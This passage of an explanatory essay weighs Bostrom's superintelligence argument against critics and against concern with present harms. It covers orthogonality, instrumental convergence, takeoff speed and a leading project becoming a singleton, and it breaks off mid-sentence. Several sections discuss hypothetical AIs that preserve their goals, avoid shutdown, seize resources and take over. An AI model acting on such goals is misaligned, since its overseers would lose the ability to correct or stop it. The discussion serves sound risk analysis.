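# Superintelligence or narrower AI systems: Bostrom's argument, Russell's account of control, and the dispute over which risk comes first

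## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Researchers, philosophers and lawmakers disagree about which dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) to address first. Some fear a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in almost every field, which could take control of the future from people. Others want attention, money and law directed first at the less capable systems that governments, hospitals and companies already use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known case for fearing superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell shares much of that fear, but he traces the danger to how people specify a machine's goals.

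The two claims do not contradict each other. The claim that a superintelligence could end human control is a forecast, and evidence about machines bears on it directly. The claim that less capable systems deserve attention first is a ranking, which also depends on what people value and what regulators can do. Someone can think the catastrophe quite possible and still want this year's budget spent on auditing benefits software. Doubt about superintelligence also does not imply a lack of concern about AI. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, thinks superintelligence is highly unlikely to come about in the way Bostrom imagines, but does not take this as a reason to be sanguine about AI's potential for harm.

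### A short history

The mathematician Alan Turing, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, told his audience to expect machines to take control eventually. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), held that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and expected such machines to design all the later ones. Bostrom argued at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human extinction is a plausible default outcome of building such machines. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want. He and his colleagues had already modelled this idea as an assistance game, in which a human and an AI share one payoff but only the human knows what it depends on. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American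 nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way.

### Terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". He does not count the chess program Deep Fritz, because it is limited to chess. He does allow restricted uses of the word, such as "engineering superintelligence" for an intellect that would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering and perhaps at nothing else. The definition does not specify how a superintelligence works or whether it has conscious experience.

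In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry from 2016, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a finer scale. He grades a machine separately in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal, where "optimal" means that nobody could do better. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The scale includes "optimal" because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a careful human.

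"Intelligence" itself is a slippery word here. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, finds three senses of it in Bostrom's book:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a single measurable quantity, somewhat like IQ
- skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends

The essay objects that different steps of Bostrom's argument need different senses of "intelligence". Rapid self-improvement is easiest to picture if intelligence is a single quantity that can increase itself. But it is easiest to accept that a brilliant machine could have an absurd goal if "intelligence" means only skill at planning.

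A narrow system is an AI system that people build or deploy for one kind of task, such as scoring benefit claims. "Narrow" describes only the range of the work. A narrow system can be better than any human at its task, like a chess program, or it can be bad at its task and still decide the income of thousands of families. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, whether or not it does them better than people. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Agency is separate from range, since the same general-purpose model can answer one question and stop, or work for days as an agent.

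Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. A world in which people survive forever without any say in their future could therefore count, while a disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not. Present harm is damage that AI systems already in use are doing to people. The two terms are not opposites, because existential risk is defined by the scale and permanence of a loss and present harm by when it occurs. Many possible harms, such as a large AI-assisted cyberattack next year, fall under neither.

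### The systems that are neither narrow nor superintelligent

The leading AI models of late 2026 are general-purpose. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and do research mathematics. People often describe the dispute as a choice between superintelligence and narrow AI, which leaves out these models even though they are the systems now in widest use.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's general-purpose model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent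 mathematicians ran several checkers over the proof and announced the next day that the steps were valid. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved before the end of the year.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. It is not by Bostrom's definition, because no single system yet does everything better than people. Even the narrower label "mathematical superintelligence" is open to argument. A mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, and Williams also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through that draft in late November. If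 it holds up, the best human minds were not so far behind on this problem.

Those who fear superintelligence tend to see such models as a step towards it. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a vast stock of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That is well above ordinary reactor fuel and well below weapons grade, so the comparison suggests that AI is moving towards danger but is still some way from it. Williams also presents another reading, that the skill may not carry far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

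People who put present harm first rely less on ranking systems by capability. They class a model mainly by what someone has deployed it to do, whom it affects, and what chance those people have to appeal. They would group a general-purpose model that acts as a companion to teenagers with the benefits software, because both are products in use, however good the model is at number theory. Critics of Bostrom's forecast often class systems by their inner workings instead. Wilks discusses Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In his account, Bostrom imagines extending such a system to the whole Library of Congress and calls the result at least weakly superintelligent, based on how much it could come to know. Wilks looks at how Watson works, and regards it as a set of shallow techniques, with no understanding of the texts it searched, that won largely because it could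 press the button faster.

The term "less capable systems" covers both narrow systems and today's general-purpose models. These systems all fall short of superintelligence, but they can do harm now. Only the general-purpose models are also plausible precursors of the superintelligence Bostrom fears, so each side can cite them as evidence.

### Four questions

Arguments about which risk comes first often run together four questions that have separate answers:

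1. How likely is the harm?
2. How soon would it come?
3. How bad would it be?
4. How much would extra effort reduce it?

In surveys that Bostrom reports, researchers answered some of these questions separately. They gave dates for human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. They also estimated how long superintelligence would take after that, and the combined sample gave a 10 percent chance of two years or less and a 75 percent chance of thirty years or less. Another question was about the long-term effect on humanity, on a scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom warned against reading much into samples so small. His own answers show that a view on one question doesn't settle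 the others. He thought the respondents gave too little probability to a late arrival of human-level AI, but he expected superintelligence to follow it sooner than they did, and he considered both extremes of outcome more likely than they had. He also wrote that no part of his argument depends on a breakthrough being near.

People confuse the dispute when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. Those who say "It is decades away, so it can wait" judge how much effort would help now by how soon the risk will arrive, and overlook the possibility that the work itself may take decades. "Extinction is the worst outcome, so it comes first" is based only on how bad the outcome would be, and "Present harm is certain and extinction is speculative" only on how likely each is.

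A rough way to combine the answers is to ask how much expected loss an extra unit of effort prevents. If the effort lowers the probability of a harm of size L by Δp, it is worth about Δp × L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research grant would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one thousandth of a percentage point. The grant would save 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000, or 80,000, lives in expectation. If the same money spent on checking a hospital's software would almost certainly save 100 lives, the research looks 800 times better. But if the true Δp is a thousandth of the guess, the research saves only 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the hospital check. Nobody can measure Δp that accurately. Wilks doubts that people can estimate even the probability of huge, rare events well, let alone small changes in it.

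Timing enters the sum less directly, by affecting whether later effort would do just as well and whose lives are at stake. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a university seminar in Karlsruhe, includes an unexpected argument about timing, which favours starting research on superintelligence early. On this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts from weaker technology takes longer to finish, so an early start would leave more years for preparation.

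### Bostrom's case as a chain of premises

Bostrom never lays out his argument formally. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, reconstructed it from the summary in his eighth chapter, and the essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* added the steps from the danger to a decision about how to use money and talent. The version below draws on both. Bostrom's book does not defend the last two steps in any detail, and step 10 adapts the essay's conclusion to the dispute over present harm.

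| | Step | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build a superintelligence, and it will be an agent. | Drexler's AI services and "AI as normal technology"; What general-purpose agents did in 2026 |
| 2 | After the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence), the first one could hold a lead large enough for world domination and become a singleton, the one effective decision-maker at the highest level. | The leading project |
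| 3 | More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning what an agent pursues for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis). | The paperclip maximizer |
| 4 | Without a special effort by its developers, its final goal may well leave out human welfare. | The off-switch game |
| 5 | Agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and removing threats (the instrumental convergence thesis). | The paperclip maximizer |
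| 6 | Human bodies are usable matter, and people depend on resources that such an agent could put to other uses. | The paperclip maximizer |
| 7 | Safety tests may not expose the danger in time, since good behaviour while weak would also serve a hostile goal. | The off-switch game; What general-purpose agents did in 2026 |
| 8 | Therefore existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. | Follows from 1 to 7 |
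| 9 | Extra work on safety has a real chance of noticeably lowering that risk. | Bostrom's 2026 timing model |
| 10 | That work should come before work on present harm. | A benefits fraud model, a hospital algorithm and a companion chatbot; The 2023 extinction statement; The EU AI Act and American AI laws |

The strength of each step matters as much as the order. Bostrom writes that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future, "could easily" have goals unlike ours and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit, and he admits to loose ends. The 2018 essay uses "likely" in each of the four premises that lead to its doom scenario, which makes its claim stronger and easier to attack. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about 6 percent. That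 would still be an alarming chance of losing everything, so a critic who wants to dismiss the danger has to do more than make each step doubtful. It is easier to argue that present harm should come first, because a critic can accept every step through step 8 and still reject 9 or 10.

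## The paperclip maximizer: Bostrom's argument about goals

The paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom introduced in 2003, is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people, though not out of malice, because their bodies contain matter that could become paperclips and because they might try to switch it off. The example has become the standard illustration of the danger Bostrom has in mind. His argument rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, one about which goals an intelligent agent could have and the other about what such an agent would do to reach them.

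### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He pictures this as a graph with intelligence and goals as its axes, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

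Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not good judgement about which goals are worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit calls the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

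Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could kill everyone to make paperclips, though many people expect that it would work out that this is wrong and stop. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he was right, the machine could know that killing is wrong and carry on because it has no desire to do right. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument does not depend on it. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might have a stronger desire to do something else. It might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

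Bostrom adds in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility. It does not imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of people. He also thinks a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on one island, would be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a claim about engineering, which the thesis does not support.

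### Five goals that many agents would share

Bostrom thinks people can predict some of what a superintelligence would do, even if it could have any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis says that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five of these instrumental goals and gives exceptions to each.

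The most familiar instrumental goal is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. But software can copy itself, so a software agent might have no reason to protect any one body or copy as long as something with the same goal carried on.

Bostrom considers "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, even more basic than survival. A paperclip maximizer that lets someone turn it into a staple maximizer should expect fewer paperclips. The reasoning covers only final goals, since any competent agent revises its plans as it learns. Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent might choose to change a final goal:

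- Other agents can see its goals, and would make better deals with it if it valued keeping its word for its own sake.
- Others care about what its goals are, and it wants to please them or to frustrate them.
- It already has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent.
- Part of its goal is expensive to store and will almost never affect a decision.

Cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and more knowledge, usually leads to better decisions. But it takes time and computing power, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need it. Some agents might have goals that involve staying ignorant of something. Bostrom expects enhancement to be very valuable in one special case, when an agent has a fairly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

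Better technology involves a similar trade-off, because it lets an agent use its resources more efficiently but takes resources to develop. Even a superintelligence that ran the world might not develop a technology if it had no use for it, had promised not to build it, or feared that rebels could use it.

The fifth goal, acquiring resources, matters most for the danger to people. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence with no interest in social status would have reason to acquire more than a modest amount of computing power, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything an agent wants, including faster computers, backups and defences. Space would also become easier to reach, and a single self-copying probe could start to colonize a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to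 plan better and protect it.

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence with a strange goal, such as making paperclips, might treat people well as long as that helped it achieve the goal. But he says its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect that destroying them would produce more paperclips.

### Exactly 32 paperclips

Giving the machine a modest goal instead would not necessarily limit the resources it uses. In another footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Suppose, using numbers that are not his, that the agent assigns a utility of 1 to a world with exactly 32 paperclips that meet the specification, and 0 to any other world. It makes the paperclips and is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.99. It could then inspect them again and correct any mistake. If each inspection halves the remaining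 doubt, expected utility rises to 0.995, then 0.9975, and so on without ever reaching 1. There is therefore no limit to the resources the agent could use to become a little more certain.

The example depends on two main assumptions. First, the agent maximizes expected utility, so it pursues even tiny gains. An agent satisfied with 99 percent certainty would have stopped at once. Second, further checking takes away nothing the agent cares about, including the chance to do something better. Even a loss of 0.0001 units of utility per inspection would make the agent stop after six, because the sixth adds about 0.00016 and the seventh would add only about 0.00008.

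Rivals make resources harder to acquire. Bostrom writes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that a latecomer may find nothing left to take. He also admits that nobody fully understands how superintelligences would behave if they were unsure whether they had rivals. His argument for unlimited acquisition is therefore strongest for a singleton, which would face no serious opposition. His conclusion that people are in danger requires a single dominant agent as well as a strange goal, and he argues separately that the leading AI project could produce such an agent.

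### Could a brilliant machine question its goal?

Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control relies on general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching a given goal.

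General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win. A machine with that ability should be able to ask whether paperclips are worth making, while one without it would be like today's chess programs, which deal only with the game and do not threaten anyone. Müller and Cannon conclude that no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

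Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program that has superhuman planning skill. In the usual story, the program can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

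The mathematician Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program can consider any thought that a person can, but has no reason to act on thoughts about ethics. It could understand that killing everyone would cause suffering and give that no weight. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that standard changing its goal will nearly always look like a mistake.

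Häggström also describes a case in which the maximizer would change its final goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer accepts, the stronger AI offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer agrees because the deal leads to more paperclips. It reflects on its final goal and replaces it using only instrumental reasoning. Häggström concludes that both premises can use the instrumental sense.

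He concedes that this reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, since he assumes that a goal like maximizing paperclips can stay fixed in a very intelligent mind. Even a perfectly moral machine might not be safe for people. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace human brains with matter that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

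Häggström's reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid. People can let a child win because they have several goals to weigh against one another, but the paperclip maximizer has only one by assumption. The reply does not show that real machines will resemble the maximizer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if that is true of every animal, it applies only to minds produced by evolution, whereas the orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind.

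### What an agent with random goals would do

In his convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that since resources would help many agents, many agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. To find out what agents would choose, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome in advance. He then uses decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, to look for options she would choose more often than chance would predict.

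He finds no tendency in a single choice between two options, because random desires are equally likely to favour either one. Three tendencies appear in more complicated choices.

Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, she chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent, so the effect can be small.

She also tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, and will certainly choose B if she changes her desires now. Changing them leads to B with new desires. Keeping them lets her choose whichever she prefers of two outcomes, A with her old desires or B with her old desires. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

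Finally, she favours options that lead to more choices later. Suppose someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and she has to take exactly one. She takes the first only if she likes it more than all the others, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. He describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play. He also warns that a more likely choice can still be very unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion may prefer round numbers, but few of them will pick exactly 500,000,000. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that builds on the convergence thesis, accepts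 that Gallow's analysis does not establish a tendency towards self-preservation.

A commenter on Gallow's online draft objected that his models leave out the actions that matter, those that give an agent more control over what happens later. The commenter sketched a model with a million steps, in which an agent could gather resources and technology early and use them afterwards, and predicted that most random agents would do so. Gallow replied that more of the possible plans begin by gaining power, which would make an agent more likely to seek it, but that those plans also leave more to chance, which would make the agent less likely to do so. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger.

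In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it allows everything the other allows and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that is alive can choose to do nothing, and so can usually match whatever would happen if it were dead. Gallow's roulette game does not fit, since Sia gains extra choices only by risking her life. Tarsney accepts that real options rarely meet this condition exactly, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

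He also proves that nobody can rank every pair of options by power in a way that predicts the choices of an agent with unknown goals. A small case of his proof has four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. The agent's choice depends on its goals. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally will choose the first option, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of the dreaded outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second option, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

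The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance at such power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. This agrees with Bostrom's qualification about rivals.

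### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. He thinks that if promotion is about probability, the best account is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he might want if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if he has no other choices.

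Sharadin applies the same test to resources. For almost any goal, an agent does better by seeking vast resources than by seeking none. But this is alarming only if agents often have to choose between the two, and people could prevent that by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. He thinks that for many goals an agent does not do better by seeking vast resources rather than moderate ones, which is the comparison that would be worrying in general. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class should avoid getting the million. Even for an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, vast resources may be useful to have but unwise to pursue, because the pursuit is difficult and can fail disastrously.

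The example of the 32 paperclips partly answers the example of the stick of gum. A strict maximizer with free resources and plenty of time could always make slightly more certain that it gets its gum. But Sharadin points out, in discussing pursuit, that resources usually aren't free. How far an agent would go therefore depends on what it would lose by trying. A superintelligence that nobody could resist would have much less to lose than one that had to fight for its resources.

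### From a possible agent to a trained one

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Bostrom's thesis covers the first two, but a catastrophe requires the third. For example, Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with other concerns like these could want more power and still stop well short of taking over.

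Thorstad also criticizes a well-known theorem about power-seeking, published in 2021 by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They start with any assignment of values to outcomes and shuffle which value belongs to which outcome. At least as many of the shuffles favour keeping more options open as favour closing them off. In their model, shutdown leaves only one state available forever, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about which values an agent will have by counting shuffles. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it is not just luck that he isn't one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more shuffles would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

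Training does sometimes produce goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of error a catastrophe would need. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it said no. That answer is weak evidence about what a more powerful agent would do, because if the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could give excellent answers about ethics and still pursue something else. Tests of how models behave as agents, including whether they protect their goals, are better evidence.

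Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes it reasonable to believe that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. His convergence thesis adds that if one did exist, with no rivals and little to lose by expanding, it would probably take resources that people need to live. Neither thesis shows that training will produce such an agent, or how likely that is. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random.

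Bostrom says that one way to predict a superintelligence's behaviour is to look at the goal its developers intend, provided they can reliably give it that goal. To show that a catastrophe is likely, he needs evidence that developers will fail to do this, or that they will succeed and the goal will turn out to be disastrous.

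## The leading project: Bostrom's argument for a single dominant agent

Bostrom's argument about goals is strongest for a machine that nobody can effectively oppose. In chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence*, he explains how one machine could reach that position. He argues that once AI reached human level it would probably improve very quickly, which could leave the leading project far ahead of the others. The leader might then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If it used that lead to suppress its rivals, the result would be a singleton, a world order with one effective decision-maker.

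Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world democracy and a set of self-enforcing global norms, so a singleton need not be a machine or a tyranny. His argument is about the danger of a singleton run by an AI whose goals take no account of people.

### How long a takeoff would last

The takeoff, in Bostrom's account, starts when a machine roughly matches a typical adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", far beyond the combined intellectual ability of humanity. He fixes both levels as of 2014, so that later human progress does not move them. He then distinguishes three speeds:

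- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments have time to try out policies, train experts and negotiate treaties.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can use the institutions and security systems they already have, but cannot build new ones in time.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Almost everything depends on what people have prepared beforehand.

Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. He admits that either of those would have no historical precedent, since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. How long the takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so someone could expect human-level AI to be a century away and still expect superintelligence to follow it within a week.

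### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's case for a quick takeoff starts from one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom calls the equation only qualitative because there is no agreed way to measure any of its three quantities. It still implies that progress speeds up if optimization power rises faster than recalcitrance.

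Bostrom expects the effort put into improving an AI system to rise in two stages. At first people supply most of it, and a system that shows great promise attracts more researchers, money and computers. Later the system may reach what he calls the crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. This is the strong form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

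*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, shows how far an ordinary tool is from the crossover. If Google made web search 10 percent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time and make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. Google would have to speed up nearly everything its employees do to get a noticeable feedback loop.

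Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Programmers might be missing a single key insight, and once they found it, their system might jump from well below human ability to well above it. A machine that had just learned to read properly could absorb a whole library in weeks. Its owners could also buy more computers, and a program that ran on one PC could grow a thousandfold for a million dollars. Bostrom calls such unused resources an "overhang".

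A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why a project would leave these resources unused until then. If reading the internet or adding computers helps, developers will presumably do both on the way to human level. This objection has held up, since developers now train language models on enormous collections of web text, using very large clusters of chips, long before the models can match people at everything. That leaves the missing insight, which nobody can rule out, and the growth in effort.

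### Three curves with the same start

How far self-improvement goes depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises. In a simple example, a system supplies all the effort itself, in an amount equal to its intelligence, I. Intelligence starts at 1 and recalcitrance at 2, so intelligence initially grows at a rate of 0.5 a year.

If recalcitrance stays at 2, then dI/dt = 0.5I, and intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 1.4 years. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises and equals 2/I, then dI/dt = 0.5I². In that case I = 1/(1 − 0.5t), which grows without limit as t approaches two years. The first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence and equals 2I, intelligence grows linearly, by 0.5 a year.

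| Years | Recalcitrance rises (2I) | Recalcitrance constant (2) | Recalcitrance falls (2/I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20.00 |
| 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 200.00 |

After six months, the three curves are too close to tell apart with a rough measurement, but eighteen months later one of them has gone to infinity.

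Bostrom illustrates his argument with falling recalcitrance. He imagines researchers whose constant effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, which is possible only if each extra unit of capability is easier to add than the last. He then includes the system's own contribution, starting from the point where it equals that of the researchers. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and the curve becomes vertical at 18 months. He doesn't believe the curve would actually become vertical, since physical limits would interfere, and he presents it as one possibility among many.

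### From a lead to a singleton

Bostrom estimated how large a lead might be by looking at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gap between the leader and its nearest follower ranged from about one month, for putting a person into space, to about five years, for missiles with several separately targeted warheads. Leads of a few months to a few years are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before the next one started. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time. Either outcome would be possible in a moderate takeoff.

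Two projects could end up far apart in capability even if their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. When the leader becomes strongly superintelligent, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use its lead to disable its rival.

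Bostrom accepts that followers can usually narrow a lead by copying the leader's work, but he thinks a follower that fell too far behind might no longer be able to use what it saw. An AI project might also leak less than a human organization, because the parts of an AI need not have interests of their own and so could not be bribed. A member of the reading group objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to admit that its own approach was worse, or might lack the right computers to run the code.

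Even a decisive strategic advantage does not guarantee a singleton, since whoever holds it has to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world, though members of the reading group disagreed about whether it could have. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) reports Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to press its advantage. One reason is that it may be more willing to take risks. American leaders would probably have refused a plan with a 50 percent chance of dominating the world and a 50 percent chance of destruction. An AI that controlled a tenth of the world's resources, and valued resources strictly in proportion to their quantity, would accept, because a 50 percent chance of everything is worth more to it than a certain tenth. This reasoning assumes an agent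 whose desire for resources never levels off, which is a disputed part of the instrumental convergence thesis.

The people who build the winning system might not control it. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, but the American government decided what to do with the bomb. Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seems close to a takeoff, if they notice it in time. A powerful state might also steal or destroy a foreign project.

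### Does improvement get harder?

If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, the explosion may never come. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system that puts all its ability into self-improvement still grows only along a straight line. He then looks for hard limits in one task that any self-improving system would need, which is prediction. He models it as Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent gives each hypothesis a starting probability (a "prior") and revises it as data arrive. Such an agent could try to improve its predictions in four ways:

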